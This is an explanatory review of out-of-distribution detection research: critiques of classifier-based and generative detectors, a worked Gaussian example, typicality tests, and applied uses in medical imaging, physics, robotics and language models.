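Li and colleagues argue that most OOD detectors measure the wrong thing. They mainly criticize detectors based on classifiers. A classifier's features show whether an input resembles the training data in ways that help distinguish the training classes, and its confidence shows whether it can choose between those classes, but neither shows whether the input comes from another source.

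One study trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and a standard distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537. The study also tested the softmax confidence of 14 networks, with ImageNet as the ordinary data. Thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted an average of 66.5% of images from three OOD datasets. At those thresholds, if 1% of inputs were OOD, only about 6% of alarms would be correct.

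Part of the error is called irreducible because even a classifier trained on features from both ordinary and OOD inputs could not fully separate the two. For the largest network tested, this part was still over 5%. But the classifier was linear, so a more flexible detector using the same features might do better.

Generative models fail for a different reason. The probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio of the OOD density to the ordinary one, and a generative model estimates only the ordinary one. In an example from Li and colleagues, ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2. Lowering the model's mean μ below 0 improves detection, and the AUROC approaches its maximum as μ goes to minus infinity, even though the model's KL divergence from the true distribution also goes to infinity.

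The example depends on the direction of the error, as a calculation for OOD data on either side shows.

| Model mean μ | KL divergence | AUROC, OOD mean 2 | AUROC, OOD mean −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.919 |

A designer who doesn't know which side the OOD data lie on gets an average of 0.71 from either wrong model and 0.855 from the right one. The example proves that a better fit doesn't guarantee better detection, but it gives no reason to prefer a bad fit.

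Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 classifier. When they gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix, the model fitted ordinary features worse but became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the training set.

One test of a modern image generator used the diffusion loss of a Diffusion Transformer, trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, as the anomaly score. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. The model often reconstructed noisy texture images accurately, though it had never trained on them, so their loss was low. This result counts against a one-sided rule, which flags only high losses. If texture images have consistently lower losses than ordinary ones, a two-sided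 test of the same loss might still detect them.

They argue that typicality does not solve the problem because somebody has to choose the statistic. For example, the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian has an atypical length but a typical average coordinate. They also say that a point at the typical distance from the centre looks highly atypical by its average, which is true of the point (1, 1, …, 1) but not of most points at that distance, whose averages are close to zero. DoSE could use both statistics to flag the centre and (1, 1, …, 1), though other unusual points would still pass.

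They recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. They found that the obvious method, training a classifier with an extra class for "anything else", works only when the extra examples resemble the OOD data it later encounters. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognized bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice.

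### Replies to the critique

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that the OOD set of one widely used benchmark included a class the model had been trained on. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so some apparent detector failures are errors in the benchmark. The paper's analysis also supports the finding that a cruder covariance matrix can improve detection.

Bomatter and Gouk agree with the critique of classifiers but are more optimistic about generative models, which did substantially better on their brain recordings. Both kinds of score predicted how well a downstream model would perform, though for different reasons. Only the generative scores protected against failures by flagging OOD recordings. Bomatter and Gouk combine the two and recommend testing detectors together with the task they are meant to protect. They suspect their results differ from those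 in computer vision partly because image benchmarks mostly test for new classes.

Three months before the critique, Ding and colleagues had reported the opposite: better density models of DINOv2 features were also better detectors. The choice of encoder may explain part of the disagreement. On features from a ResNet-50 variant, Ding and colleagues' diffusion model had an average AUROC of 0.832, while a simple nearest-neighbour distance had 0.897. The more elaborate density model therefore had no advantage on the kind of features Li and colleagues used.

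None of these papers defends typicality tests against the objection that the choice of statistic is arbitrary.

### Uses outside the image benchmarks

A brief search of preprints up to October 2026 found no account of a typicality test or DoSE in routine use. Most of the applied studies it found use a one-sided likelihood or another kind of score.

The best-documented test of typicality on data from a possible application used the brain recordings. Typicality's AUROC ranged from chance to 0.975, depending on how Bomatter and Gouk had altered the recordings. These results cover only simulated faults, so they don't show how well typicality detects faults that occur in a clinic.

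In medical imaging, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* cites a study by Abdi and colleagues, who claim in their title that typicality "excels likelihood" in this field. When Ding and colleagues used the plain likelihood of features to look for tumours, a threshold that accepted 95% of tumour-free images also accepted 45% of images with tumours, even with the best encoder. If 1% of images contained a tumour, only about one in ten flagged images would have one, which is far too few for diagnosis.

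Physicists also mostly flag low likelihoods. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) describes this practice in searches for unknown particles, for streams of stars in data from the Gaia space telescope, and for discrepancies between cosmological theory and observation. In *Unsupervised in-distribution anomaly detection of new physics through conditional density estimation* (2020), Stein, Seljak and Dai instead looked for anomalies in regions of high density. In a blind challenge with simulated particle collisions, they found a new particle that appeared in 0.08% of one million events. A detector with the 90% and 5% rates used above would flag about 50,700 of these events, and 720 of them would contain the new particle. But a physicist can look for an unusual group among many events without classifying each one correctly.

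Robotics has several related detectors. *RC-NF* (2026) monitors robot arms with a flow derived from Glow and uses the negative log-likelihood as a one-sided anomaly score. The flow takes the robot's state and task as additional inputs, so the same movement can be normal in one task and suspicious in another. *Making the Flow Glow* (2024) applies the gradients of a flow to robot perception in severe lighting. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) compares a flow trained on a network's internal features with a model that predicts how objects will move. The flow's decisions were less reliable, and their quality depended strongly on the training run. A designer would therefore have to revalidate a flow-based detector after every retraining.

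For text, *Trust The Typical* (2026) shows that researchers are interested in typicality for language-model safety, but the search found no measurements from a deployed language model. Li and colleagues tested classifier-based scores on BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary sentence pairs, the scores also accepted about 95% of pairs from a dataset based on image captions, which is no better than random guessing.
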